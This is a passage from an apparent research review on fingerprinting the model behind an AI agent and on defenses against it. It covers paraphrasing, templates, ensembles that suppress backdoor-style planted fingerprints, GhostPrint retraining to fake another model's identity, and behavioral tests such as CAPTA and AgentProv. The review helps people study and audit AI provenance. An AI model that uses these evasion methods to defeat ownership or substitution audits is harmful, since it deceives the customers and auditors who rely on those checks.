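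The paraphrasing experiment covers only this linking task. GPT-4o mini reworded every message from the agent, with instructions to preserve the meaning, facts and order of the messages. The AUC fell by 0.10, but with ten pairs of conversations it still reached 0.94 against agents running on GPT-4.1 nano. White and colleagues infer that their linking method depends more on content and tone than on surface style.

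The linking result shows that traces of the system prompt survive paraphrasing. For example, an agent told to be cheerful may still offer encouragement after a second model has changed every sentence. The result doesn't show that a merchant can still name the base model. White and colleagues didn't run their 98% classifier on paraphrased conversations. It relies on words and punctuation, which a rewriter changes, so it would probably do badly until they retrained it.

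If the furniture maker asks for quotes under two company names, linking could also show the merchant that both inquiries come from the same agent. The merchant could then pool the linked conversations and identify the model from the larger sample. White and colleagues similarly recommend that investigators group suspicious conversations first and then trace them to a provider.

Keeping the exchange short makes linking harder. In tests on GPT-4.1 nano without paraphrasing, the AUC was 0.871 with three turns, 0.815 with two and 0.688 with only the first turn. Removing punctuation changed the AUC by only about 0.02, so the furniture maker would gain little from a script that only deletes commas and exclamation marks.

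### Paraphrasing more than once

Paraphrasing was already a known way to evade software that detects machine-written text. Krishna and colleagues reported this in a 2023 paper, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tested repeated paraphrasing, in which each pass rewrites the output of the last. According to White and colleagues, paraphrasing usually defeats watermarks and statistical detectors such as DetectGPT unless they have specific defenses. They also cite MGTBench, an earlier benchmark in which a method for identifying the source model failed on paraphrased text.

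Those results don't transfer directly to a deployer hiding its model. Many text watermarks depend on the choice of individual words, so replacing enough words removes them. A merchant can also use an answer's length, the points it covers and their order, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. By the inequality above, a second pass can't increase the distance between two models. But if the first pass has already replaced the words that identify the model, the second may do little more than replace them again.

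Errors accumulate with each rewriting pass. If a rewriter preserves every term of an offer 99% of the time, five passes preserve them all about 95% of the time. A deployer who wants to hide more would do better to discard information, for example by summarizing, than to repeat the same kind of paraphrase.

### Changed prices and missing negatives

Even one pass is risky in a negotiation. If 1% of rewritten messages contained a wrong term, a negotiation of twelve messages would have an 11% chance of containing at least one. Kurian and colleagues checked whether the meaning had survived by comparing the original and rewritten answers with cosine similarity. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, a and b, and computes

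cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The simplest version counts how often each word occurs. If the rewriter changes only "$30" to "$32" in a reply of 20 different words, the similarity is 19/20, or 0.95. If it instead drops only the word "not", the similarity is √(19/20), or 0.975. The averages for the seven instructions lay between 0.944 and 0.968, so by this measure a rewrite that reversed a refusal by dropping "not" would score higher than a typical successful rewrite.

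Kurian and colleagues don't name the method behind their scores. An embedding model would give different scores for these two examples, but it also usually gives high scores to texts on the same subject with nearly the same words. An average can also hide a few serious errors. If 19 replies out of 20 came back unchanged and the other had a similarity of 0.12, the average would be 0.956, the same as for the sixth instruction.

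They ranked the instructions by the formula

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × (1 − identification accuracy)

Similarity varied so little that it could change the score by only 0.012, while identification accuracy could change it by 0.115, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how much each instruction lowered LLMmap's accuracy. This is a reasonable way to find an instruction that hides the model, but neither figure measures how often the rewriter changes a commitment, which a furniture maker also needs to know.

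The first instruction is particularly unsuitable for business messages because it tells the rewriter to replace identifying details with plausible false ones. This makes sense when a user asks who developed the model, but in a negotiation the rewriter might treat a warehouse address or product code as identifying and invent another.

Kurian and colleagues also tried using a third model to judge whether the rewritten answer matched the original. They abandoned it because its scores were inconsistent, it took much longer and it added little beyond what cosine similarity already showed. They suggest regenerating any answer whose similarity falls below a threshold, but this check would miss a changed price for the reason above.

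Ordinary software can check some things more reliably than a language model can. It can replace each figure with a placeholder such as [PRICE] before the rewrite, then check that each placeholder appears exactly once in the result and restore the figures. This prevents the rewriter from changing $30 to $32. The rewriter could still change "at least 400 sheets" to "up to 400 sheets" or drop a "not," so it is safer to send a binding acceptance without rewriting it.

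Code needs similar protection, because a rewriter can break a program by renaming a variable in one place but not another, or by changing a quotation mark or, in Python, the indentation. The deployer can exempt code from rewriting, but the code then keeps the original model's style, such as how it names variables and writes comments. A purchasing agent rarely sends code, though it may send order data in a fixed format that the merchant's software has to read.

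### Delay and cost

Suppose the purchasing agent's model takes 0.5 seconds to start and then produces 100 tokens per second. A 300-token answer starts to appear after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 3.5 seconds. If a rewriter of the same speed waits for the full answer before starting, its first words appear after 4 seconds and its last after 7.

The rewriter can start sooner if it works sentence by sentence. Suppose the answer has 15 sentences of 20 tokens each. The first sentence is complete at 0.7 seconds, and its rewritten version begins to appear at 1.2 seconds. If the rewriter finishes each sentence before starting the next, the 0.5-second startup delay occurs 15 times, and the answer takes longer than with a full rewrite. If the deployer sends each sentence to a separate call as soon as it is ready, the calls overlap and the answer ends at 4.2 seconds.

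| Arrangement | First words appear | Answer ends |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Rewriting the whole answer | 4.0 s | 7.0 s |
| One sentence at a time, in sequence | 1.2 s | 11.2 s |
| One sentence at a time, calls overlapping | 1.2 s | 4.2 s |

Overlapping calls add only 0.7 seconds, which would be acceptable in most chat applications, but they hide the model less well because a rewriter with only one sentence to work on can't reorder the points, merge two sentences or shorten the answer as a whole. Paraphrasing is also harder when a sentence begins with "That" and the rewriter doesn't have the sentence before it.

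In the plywood negotiation, the merchant's agent is software and can easily wait seven seconds. But if rewriting the whole answer doubles the time per token, a merchant who compares response times with message lengths may notice that something is processing the text twice. The furniture maker can prevent this by sending every reply after the same delay, such as ten seconds.

Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and the agent's model processes 3,000 input tokens of instructions and conversation to produce a 300-token answer. The original call then costs as much as 4,500 input tokens. A rewriter at the same price receives a 150-token instruction and the 300-token answer and writes 300 tokens, which costs as much as 1,950 input tokens and adds 43% to the bill. Rewriting one sentence at a time repeats the instruction 15 times and adds 90%. With a rewriter that costs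 a tenth as much per token, the increases are about 4% and 9%.

Kurian and colleagues think a smaller, specialized model could do the rewording with less delay and at lower cost. They didn't test one or systematically compare rewriters. For the furniture maker, mistakes matter more than fees, because a few thousand extra tokens cost very little compared with an order of 400 sheets at $30.

### Fixed message templates

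The furniture maker can discard even more of the model's original answer than a summary does by sending only fixed sentences. The purchasing agent's model fills in a form with a decision, a quantity, a price and a delivery date, and ordinary software inserts these into a sentence such as "We offer $30 per sheet for 400 sheets, delivered by May 12." The wording is the same whichever model filled in the form. This needs no second model, so the delay is negligible and the price is copied exactly.

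Templates remove the evidence in word choice, punctuation, layout and the order of points. They also block probes that depend on a written answer, because the form has no field for a favorite color or an opinion on climate change. The merchant can then use only response times and the contents of the form.

Those contents can still identify a model. If the agent can accept, reject or make a counteroffer, and can choose among 20 prices and five delivery dates, the form has 300 possible combinations. One message can carry at most 8.2 bits (log₂ 300), more than the 5.4 bits (log₂ 42) needed to identify one of 42 equally likely models. Models often make the same choices, so a real message reveals far less than the maximum. Over many messages, however, a consistent preference for early delivery or small concessions would be visible whatever the template.

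The main drawback of templates is their inflexibility. If 30 of the 400 sheets arrive with water damage, the merchant may propose a partial credit and a replacement delivery, but a form for price and quantity has no field for this. The furniture maker could let the model write freely in such cases, but the merchant could then obtain free text by raising an unusual problem. Passing these cases to an employee avoids this, but it slows replies and brings back some of the work the agent was supposed to save. Templates therefore suit repeat orders with standard terms much better than a first negotiation with a new supplier.

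## 2025–2026: combining models and retraining them to imitate others

When a negotiation needs free text instead of templates, the furniture maker can have several models work on each reply, whereas a router picks one. Most studies of combining models test whether it defeats a planted fingerprint, which the developer would check for but the merchant would not.

### Three ways to combine models

The models can write together one token at a time. Each member of the ensemble lists its most likely next tokens, software combines the lists and picks one token, and every member continues from the same text. The simplest rule averages the probabilities. With M members, the score of token x is

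p(x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(x)

where p_m(x) is the probability that member m gives to x.

In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added a filter that normally keeps a token only if at least two models list it. In an invented example, a developer has trained model A to answer "Iris" when someone asks about its favorite wood, and the furniture maker combines A with B and C. Each model lists three candidate tokens.

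| Next token | A | B | C | Plain average | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.92 | not listed | not listed | 0.307 | removed |
| Oak | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Birch | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| Ash | not listed | not listed | 0.12 | 0.040 | removed |
| Walnut | not listed | 0.10 | not listed | 0.033 | removed |

The plain average picks "Iris" because A gives it such a high probability, even though neither of the other models lists it. The filter removes "Iris," and the ensemble answers "Oak." The real lists had 20 tokens each, so the filter would seldom remove an ordinary word that the other models also gave a reasonable probability.

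The models can also write separate answers and choose one. In the version that Fu and colleagues tested, each model scores the other models' answers by perplexity,

exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | earlier tokens))

which is high when the model finds the text surprising. It then votes for the answer with the lowest score. The answer with the most votes goes out, and a tie goes to a model designated as primary. If A is primary and writes "Iris," B and C will normally both vote against it. But if B votes for A's answer, C for B's and A for C's, the vote is tied and "Iris" goes out after all.

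Finally, one model can merge several drafts into a new answer. The result has the merging model's style, as with a rewriter, but its content comes from several sources. Merging is risky in a negotiation. If one draft offers $30 per sheet with delivery and another offers $28 with pickup from the merchant's yard, the merged reply could offer $30 with pickup, which is worse for the furniture maker than either draft.

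### Suppressing planted fingerprints

Fu and colleagues tested the token filter and the vote on three kinds of planted fingerprint. Each ensemble combined a primary model with two others, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each model had ten planted pairs of trigger and response. The table gives the share of the primary model's planted responses that each method suppressed, averaged over six primary models.

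| Trigger and planted response | Token filter | Vote on finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| A garbled message and a fixed decoding of it | 100% | 98% |
| An odd question, such as one about cloud shapes, and an unrelated word | 100% | 100% |
| A request for a short summary and an ordinary-looking sentence | 100% | 78% |

The vote did worst on the ordinary-looking sentences because the other models don't assign them very low probabilities. With Llama 2 7B as the primary model, it suppressed only five of the ten. In the main experiments, the token filter suppressed at least 90% of the triggers for each model, and it still worked even when the developer knew about the ensemble and tested every member's triggers.

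Plain averaging gave erratic results. It suppressed none of Mistral 7B's garbled-message fingerprints in an ensemble of two, all of them in an ensemble of three, and 40% in an ensemble of four. The invented example suggests that the outcome depends on how confident the planted model is and whether the others agree on an alternative.

A deployer who has only one good model can suppress planted fingerprints too. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, assuming that the deployer has the model's weights but no other model of the same quality. Some fingerprints rely on memorized responses, which models usually give with abnormally high confidence, so the deployer's software can watch for this in the opening tokens and block the suspicious word and its close variants. When a fingerprint depends on strange,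 machine-generated strings, the software can use a small language model to measure the perplexity of each incoming message and refuse those with high perplexity. For watermarks, the software estimates which word pairs the developer has favored and makes them less likely.

| Kind of fingerprint | Schemes tested | Best suppression rate | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized response to a readable trigger | 5 | 94–100% | Up to about 10% |
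| Memorized response to a garbled trigger | 1 | 100% | Under 5% |
| Response to a machine-generated string | 3 | 100% | Almost none |
| Watermark on answers about one subject | 1 | 65% | 8% |

The accuracy figures compare scores on four standard ability tests with those of the same model before the attack. The suppression rates depend on how strictly the developer checks the reply. For example, the EditMF scheme plants invented facts about fictional novels. When the developer asked about each fact in four different ways and accepted a single correct answer as proof, suppression fell to about 70% on a Llama model. A developer could also strengthen the watermark test by asking more questions.

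### What suppression leaves in the text

Neither study tested whether an outsider could still recognize the model by its ordinary style. The single-model attacks probably do little to prevent that recognition. Nasery and colleagues blocked memorized words only within the first 16 tokens, so about 95% of a 300-token reply would come from the model's usual probabilities. The perplexity filter does not change answers to ordinary questions.

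Nasery and colleagues argued that style classifiers are of limited use because they can only choose from a fixed list of models, but LLMmap's open version isn't restricted to such a list.

The token filter changes much more of the text, but it only removes tokens missing from the other members' lists. A stock opening such as "Certainly" may well be on every list of 20. Suppose A gives it a probability of 0.9 and B and C give it 0.05 each. Its average of 0.33 can be the highest score if B and C spread the rest of their probability over several other openings. Because this ensemble always picks the token with the highest score, every reply would begin with "Certainly," although B and C rarely use the word.

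The filter is therefore good at removing very unusual behavior, and a planted fingerprint has to be very unusual to prove ownership. Models' ordinary styles differ largely in how often they use the same common words, which the merchant can still measure.

### A fingerprint made from near-ties

A developer can also avoid planting anything unusual. LLMPrint, a method that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, looks for prompts on which an existing model is almost undecided between two words. Each prompt begins with an instruction to output a random word, followed by 20 tokens that a search program adjusts to minimize

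−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻| + β max(0, log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z⁺)

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's scores for the two words, for example "oak" and "birch," and σ maps their difference to a number between 0 and 1. The first term favors "oak," and the second keeps its lead small, because an unrelated model is unlikely to have the same narrow preference. The last term sums over all other tokens and keeps them from displacing the pair. The constants α and β set the terms' relative weights.

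The developer prepares 300 such prompts, counts how many of the preferences a suspect model shares, and compares that count with those of 13 unrelated models. Using text replies alone, Hu and colleagues recognized 87% to 96% of retrained versions of five base models and 81% to 98% of versions compressed to lower numerical precision. They wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models.

They also tested LLMPrint on Llama 3 8B against opponents who retrained the model to escape detection. The results depended heavily on what the opponent knew:

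- With only a general description of the method, opponents rarely escaped, and LLMPrint still recognized 96.7% of the models.
- With the opening instruction and the search settings, but not the word pairs, they reduced detection to 16.7%.
- With the prompts and word pairs as well, they escaped every time.

Hu and colleagues consider this strong robustness, but the 16.7% is a serious weakness. Keeping the 300 finished prompts secret isn't enough if the opponent can guess the instruction they share. Hu and colleagues published theirs, so a developer who adopts LLMPrint should write a different one.

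Perplexity filters are a weaker defense against LLMPrint than against the machine-generated strings in the other study. About 81% of LLMPrint's prompts passed such a filter, and these were enough to recognize 92% of the retrained versions of Llama 3 8B. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different filters and thresholds.

LLMPrint would be of little use to the timber merchant, because with text replies alone it sends each of the 300 prompts 100 times, or 30,000 messages in all. It needs only 300 messages when log-probabilities are available, which gives a deployer another reason to withhold them. LLMPrint recognized 64 of 70 models made by merging Llama 3 8B's weights with those of other models. Hu and colleagues did not test it on ensembles that combine outputs, where averaging in another model's probabilities could more easily reverse a narrow preference.

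### An ensemble can have its own signature

An ensemble whose members and combining rule stay the same gives each possible answer a fixed probability, just as a single model does. In LLMmap's notation, it is another v. A merchant could store the ensemble's signature under a label such as "furniture maker's agent" and recognize it at the next inquiry.

Always picking the highest-scoring token makes this easier, because the same question in the same context gets the same answer every time. If the software instead samples one-word answers from the unweighted average of the members' probabilities, each answer is as likely as it would be from a router that picks a member at random. In longer replies the ensemble and the router differ, because each member of the ensemble continues text that the others helped to choose.

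A merchant can recognize the ensemble without learning which models are in it. Forty-two candidate models can form 11,480 groups of three, and each group can be weighted in different ways. A merchant who can't name the members can't rent the same combination and rehearse against it overnight. The merchant can still record how the ensemble bargains in each negotiation, and predict from those records that it will concede on price before it concedes on delivery. The furniture maker could change the members between negotiations, which would make the records less useful but would also make its own bargaining less consistent.

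The vote on finished answers hides the individual models less well, because one model writes each reply in full. The merchant can analyze the replies as if they came from a router. If the primary model wins most of the votes and ties, the merchant may see few replies from the other models.

A deployer that rents its models may be unable to combine their outputs token by token. This requires a list of likely tokens from every model at every step, and many providers no longer return log-probabilities. Token-level ensembles are therefore practical mainly for deployers that run open-weight models themselves.

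### Retraining a small model to pass for a larger one

A deployer who holds a model's weights can also retrain it to imitate another. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) describe GhostPrint, a method a dishonest provider could use to hide model substitution in this way. A furniture maker could use the same approach to mislead the merchant into rehearsing against the wrong model.

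The study first examines how closely a small model can imitate a large one after inexpensive retraining. Let W be a weight matrix in the large model, W′ the corresponding matrix in the small one, and R = W − W′ the difference between them. The ranks k₁ and k₂ count the independent directions in which W and W′ can change their inputs. The retraining adds a correction of rank r, so it can repair at most r directions. If r is less than k₁ − k₂, the total squared error left over is at least

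(k₁ − k₂ − r) · s²

where s is the smallest nonzero singular value of R. If the ranks differ by ten and r is four, at least six directions remain uncorrected. An identifier with unlimited questions and a good enough classifier could in principle detect them.

Real identifiers ask a limited set of questions. Averaged over those questions, the smallest achievable squared error is at most

‖R‖² · Σ_{i>r} λ_i

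where ‖R‖ is the largest singular value of R and λ_i measures how much the questions vary along direction i, in descending order. If the questions vary in only four directions and r is four, the sum is zero and the imitation can be perfect on those questions. A weak classifier has a similar effect. If C is a weight matrix in the classifier, the worst error it can detect is the (r + 1)-th singular value of CᵀR, which is zero when C has rank r or less.

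These results cover one matrix at a time, while a language model has many, with nonlinear steps between them. They help explain why imitation can work but don't predict how often it will. Zhang and colleagues measured how often it succeeds against LLMmap, against Sun and colleagues' style classifier, and against a token-matching test like the one Cai and colleagues used. The table gives the share of trials in which the small model passed for the large one, before and after retraining.

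| Small model and its target | LLMmap | Style classifier | Token-matching test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B as Gemma 1.1 7B | 12% → 95% | 7% → 59% | 7% → 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% | 7% → 71% | 33% → 40% |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6% → 80% | 29% → 64% | 43% → 60% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% → 0% | 1% → 95% | 0% → 33% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 1.1 7B | 0% → 6% | 1% → 97% | 0% → 7% |

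Within a family, GhostPrint fooled LLMmap in 76% to 95% of trials. Across families, it almost always failed against LLMmap but nearly always fooled the style classifier. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty across families to differences in style and vocabulary, but those differences should also have helped the style classifier. A likelier explanation is that the style classifier only had to separate two models. When the two come from different families, it can rely on a few obvious differences, which retraining can copy. LLMmap, by contrast, had to choose among 52 models and used direct questions about identity.

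The token-matching test was weak because it used only one prompt and ten answers per trial. Even the unmodified Phi-3 mini passed it 43% of the time.

The imitation works mainly on the tests it was trained for. Versions of GhostPrint trained against the style classifier and the token-matching test, but not LLMmap, passed LLMmap in 0% to 20% of trials. In the main experiments, the test questions were new but came from the same collections as the training questions. Retraining could have little effect on answers to questions unlike those in the collections.

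Retraining also doesn't give the small model the large one's abilities. Gemma 2B solved 10.7% of a set of school math problems before retraining and 8.7% afterwards, compared with 49.6% for Gemma 7B. The other two models lost at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the three ability tests, but they also remained well below the models they imitated in math. The merchant might still do well after rehearsing against the wrong model, because the actual agent is a weaker negotiator.

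Zhang and colleagues compared GhostPrint with simpler methods, including rewriting. With rewriting, LLMmap identified the model as the target in 20%, 40% and 0% of the trials within the three families. These figures don't measure how well rewriting hides a model, because a trial counted as a failure if LLMmap identified a rewritten Phi-3 mini as some third model, even though the real model had not been identified. An adaptive identifier, which the experiments did not include, might still recognize a model that GhostPrint had successfully disguised as its target.

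### What combining and retraining cost

Suppose two models produce 100 tokens per second and a third produces 50, and each takes 0.5 seconds to start. The answer has 300 tokens, and the conversation and token prices are the same as in the rewriting example. The calculation leaves out the time to combine token lists or score answers, and assumes the merging model receives only the drafts and a short instruction.

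| Arrangement | First words appear | Answer ends | Cost compared with one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fast model | 0.5 s | 3.5 s | 1 |
| Three models, token by token | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | 3.0 |
| Three models, vote on finished answers | 6.5 s | 6.5 s | 3.4 |
| Three drafts, merged by a fast model | 7.0 s | 10.0 s | 3.6 |

Every ensemble is limited by the speed of its slowest member. Ensembles that write token by token are particularly sensitive to brief delays, because all members have to wait for each other at every step. If each of three models independently stalls on 5% of tokens, the ensemble stalls on about 14%. A deployer who hosts the models also needs enough memory to keep all three loaded.

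Models from different families divide text into different tokens, which complicates any token-by-token method. One model may have a single token for "birch" while another writes "bir" and then "ch." Software that compares the models' lists of candidate tokens literally then finds no match, even though both models are producing the same word. This is a particular problem for the filter that Fu and colleagues tested, because it keeps everything on both lists when they have nothing in common, which could let a planted word back in.

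Combining models can improve accuracy. The token filter's average score on six standard tests matched or beat that of the best individual member in every ensemble that Fu and colleagues tried. The vote depended more on the primary model than the filter did, and when that model was much weaker than the others, the vote never matched the best member. The researchers chose the two supporting models for their scores on the same tests, so a furniture maker with less suitable models might see less improvement. They found that three models worked best overall, which suggests that a fourth or fifth adds more expense than benefit.

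With retraining, only one model runs for each reply, but the training has to be repeated when the developer of the imitated model releases an update, because the retrained model imitates only the old version. A new identification method may also require more training. Zhang and colleagues extended GhostPrint by adding a set of weights for each new test. A version trained against all three tests passed LLMmap in 77% to 86% of trials and the style classifier in 51% to 58%. A deployer would have to know which test the tester uses before it could train against it.

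## 2026: identification from choices and actions

Message templates and rewriters disguise the purchasing agent's prose but leave its actions unchanged. Models differ in which of several suitable tools they pick, what they try after a call fails, and how they navigate a website. Changing these actions can change the result of the task. Different observers can record different actions as evidence.

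| Action | Example | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking an option | Choosing a carrier on an order form | The service that offers the options |
| Recovering from an error | Resubmitting a rejected order reference | The service that rejects it |
| Moving through a website | Clicking, scrolling and pausing in an online catalog | The website's operator |
| Calling a tool | Using one of three calendar programs | The deployer, or a customer who rents the model through an API |

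(An eavesdropper on the encrypted connection to the model has other evidence. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, told ten models apart with 97.7% accuracy from the size and timing of data packets, but a merchant doesn't normally see that traffic.)

### CAPTA: a CAPTCHA without a right answer

Suppose the merchant puts its stock levels behind a verification page. When the purchasing agent requests them, the merchant's server returns ten multiple-choice questions instead. The agent answers them because it can't finish its task otherwise, and the server then releases the stock levels so the agent can continue. CAPTA works this way, although Yan and colleagues tested it with a weather service.

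Good models give the same answer to questions that have a correct one, so CAPTA uses questions about preferences instead. When asked 20 times to pick a color of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue. The wording matters a great deal, as two questions with the same six options show.

| Model | "Which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa?" | "Choose one African animal." |
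|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Lion (20 of 20) | Giraffe (20) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lion (20) | Elephant (18), giraffe (2) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Lion (20) | Zebra (17), lion (3) |
| Kimi K2.6 | Lion (20) | Lion (20) |

To find questions of the second kind, Yan and colleagues had two models write 275 candidates and seven models list possible answers to each. They ranked the questions by

D = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ_o f(o)/7

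where V is the set of all valid answers listed and f(o) is the number of models that listed answer o. D is zero when all seven models list the same answers, and rises as their lists overlap less.

CAPTA then adjusts the options for the 30 best questions. Each question starts with up to 30 sensible options and a few invalid ones, and another model proposes options to remove. Removing an option that all the models favor can reveal differences between them. When four models had to choose a token for a board game, all of them picked the meeple (a small wooden figure) every time. Without the meeple, each model nearly always picked a different token (the knight, the thimble, the cone or the car).

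After each removal, CAPTA tests the models again and measures three things: how much an answer reveals about the model, how often the best guess from a single answer would be right, and how consistently each model picks the same option. It keeps the change if at least two of these improve. Within 12 rounds per question, this raised the average accuracy of identifying a model from a single question from 47.2% to 67.2% among seven models, where random guessing would give 14.3%.

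Finally, each candidate model answers each question about 50 times, and CAPTA stores the frequencies as

P(option) = (times chosen + 1) / (50 + number of options)

The added 1 gives a nonzero probability to options that a model never chose. It also prevents any single answer from favoring one model over another by more than 51 to 1, so one odd answer doesn't rule out the right model.

### From a few answers to a name

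Suppose model A picks birch with probability 0.9 and model B picks it with probability 0.2. If the purchasing agent picks birch in three separate sessions, the evidence favors A by

(0.9 / 0.2)³ = 4.5³ ≈ 91 to 1

A merchant who first thought the two models equally likely would now be about 99% sure of A. If B were ten times as common among purchasing agents, the odds in favor of A would be only about 9 to 1. The multiplication assumes the answers are independent, so three picks in one conversation would count for less.

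CAPTA does the same calculation with different questions and 25 models. It adds the logarithms of the stored probabilities and picks the model with the highest total, treating all models as equally common. It was right 95% of the time with seven questions and 99.0% with ten. With ten questions, its accuracy was lowest for Grok 4.5, at 93.4%. When it got Grok 4.5 wrong, it mostly mistook it for Grok 4.6. With 21 questions, accuracy reached 99% for every model.

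The questions were chosen using only seven of the 25 models, but CAPTA recognized the other 18 almost as well. A merchant can add a new model just by collecting its answers, at an estimated cost of $4.50 to $16.90. Yan and colleagues put the cost of the whole preparation at $485.

They also tested four widely used agents, OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness, each with seven models. Average accuracy across these 28 pairs was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30, collected over three visits. Identification was easier in this test because there were only seven candidates and they had collected the reference answers with a description of the same weather task.

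Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw was the hardest pair to identify, with 67.1% accuracy from ten answers. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices. Accuracy rose to 96.5% with 30 answers, so an unfamiliar system prompt delays identification but may not prevent it.

The task can change the answers too. When asked to choose a museum exhibit, MiniMax-M3 most often chose a dinosaur in a neutral setting, but usually chose something related to space when it was looking up a flight. Reference answers from the neutral setting still gave 98.9% identification accuracy on the flight task. A furniture maker's instructions would probably affect answers about wood more than answers about African animals, and a merchant can choose its questions accordingly.

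Asking CAPTA's ten questions is much more practical for the merchant than asking for 120 random words during a negotiation. The questions fit on one page and don't have to look like part of the bargaining.

### Which tool an agent calls

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, apply a similar idea to model substitution. Their auditor asks a model to schedule a meeting, for example, and offers three calendar tools with equally detailed descriptions. It does this with 20 sets of interchangeable tools, 50 times each, and shuffles the order of the tools each time. It then compares how often the service and a trusted copy of the promised model chose each tool:

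T = Σ_k |φ_k(service) − φ_k(reference)|²

φ_k is the list of frequencies for set k, scaled so that the frequencies from all 20 sets add up to one. A shuffling test like the one Cai and colleagues used checks whether T could be due to chance.

The test told the two models apart in all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarm when it compared a model with itself. It also distinguished nine OpenAI models from one another. An audit takes 1,000 calls and costs less than a dollar. Replacing the tools' names with random strings made no difference in an experiment with 12 models, so the preferences don't depend on familiar brand names.

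Tool choices were also less sensitive to hidden system prompts than text was. Wang and colleagues ran five models with each of three system prompts and compared each combination with the same model without a system prompt. The token-matching test described earlier wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 cases and the rank-based test in 8, but AgentProv did so only once. This makes AgentProv a fairer audit and suggests that a deployer can't hide a model's tool preferences just by adding instructions.

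The merchant doesn't see the purchasing agent's calendar tools, but it could offer several equivalent ways to check stock and record which one the agent uses.

### How an agent recovers from an error

In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) deliberately cause errors by telling an agent to copy an awkward string, such as an order number containing an invisible character, into a tool call. The tool expects the call in JSON, a structured data format. Some models copy the string correctly, but others produce invalid JSON, and the tool returns an error. The agent then tries to repair the call.

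Models that divide text into tokens in the same way tend to fail in the same way, but they repair the error differently. In one example, Llama 3 8B often cut off the string and failed again, while Llama 3 70B more often encoded the troublesome character correctly. AgentTrace records the first outcome E and the sequence of repairs r₁, r₂ and so on, and calculates

P(sequence | model) = P(E | model) · P(r₁ | E, model) · P(r₂ | r₁, E, model) · …

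from practice runs with each model.

The method identified the right one of six models 96.0% of the time with 50 strings and 92.8% of the time with ten. Using the first outcome alone, its accuracy was 66.8%, almost exactly what it would be if the method always recognized the model's family but guessed at random between the two Llama models and between the two Qwen models. Counting the repairs without their order gave 77.0%, so the order matters.

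All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer such errors. The researchers kept the surrounding software the same and could see every failed call, but the merchant would see a failure only if the purchasing agent submitted the faulty order number.

### How an agent moves through a website

A website operator can identify a model without asking it anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and pauses. The researchers trained a classifier on these records and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of a model's sessions the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model.

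The classifier's F1 scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.96, and the average over complete sessions was 0.75. It needed a fairly long session to do well, with an average F1 of 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Unfamiliar models were harder. In three of the four sets of tasks, the classifier did worse than chance at recognizing that one of them, Seed-2.0-Lite, was new.

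The result depended heavily on the harness, the software that carries out the model's clicks and tool calls. A classifier trained on one harness performed close to chance on another, though training on both raised its score to between 0.74 and 0.81. If a furniture maker used its own browsing software, the model behind it would be hard to identify this way, because the merchant can't rent that software to collect examples. The software would not give the same protection against CAPTA, which used one set of reference answers for four different agents.

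### Coding agents and attackers

Coding agents leave longer records of their actions. LIDAR, a method from *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), gives a coding agent specially designed tasks and identifies its model from how it solves them. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) report in *Say Shibboleth* that LIDAR was tested on 36 models and two harnesses. They also describe Trace, a method that recognized the model family behind an attacking agent from its typed commands in 98% of sessions, though with only seven candidate models and a single scenario.

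*Say Shibboleth* is also about agents that carry out attacks. Pasquini and colleagues built honeypots, decoy servers that attract attackers, and gave the decoys' passwords and keys only to agents that filled in certain forms. One field asked for the model's name as if this were a technical requirement. Others asked for a change record or a risk assessment, which gave the researchers prose to analyze.

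Among 15 models, the name the agent declared was right in 84% to 90% of runs, if the researchers ignored names that agents often borrow, such as GPT-4o. Using the agent's prose as well as the declared name raised accuracy to 90% to 92% on the two decoys that collected prose. The prose alone identified the right model only about half the time, and a rewriter might reduce this further.

A rewriter can't change the evidence about the harness. One decoy left a request unanswered for 150 seconds and recorded when the agent's software gave up. It also leaked passwords in several formats, because each harness hides different formats from its model. These tests and a check for simultaneous requests correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. A merchant could similarly use a slow web page to learn the furniture maker's harness, but not its model.

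### Defenses that the researchers tested

Several of these studies tried to disguise the agent. The table compares an identifier that ignores the disguise with one that adapts to it.

| Defense | Identifier that doesn't adapt | Identifier that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Random pauses between browsing actions | Score falls sharply | Score largely recovers after retraining |
| A browsing procedure prescribed in the prompt | F1 falls from 0.917 to 0.443 | 0.955 after retraining |
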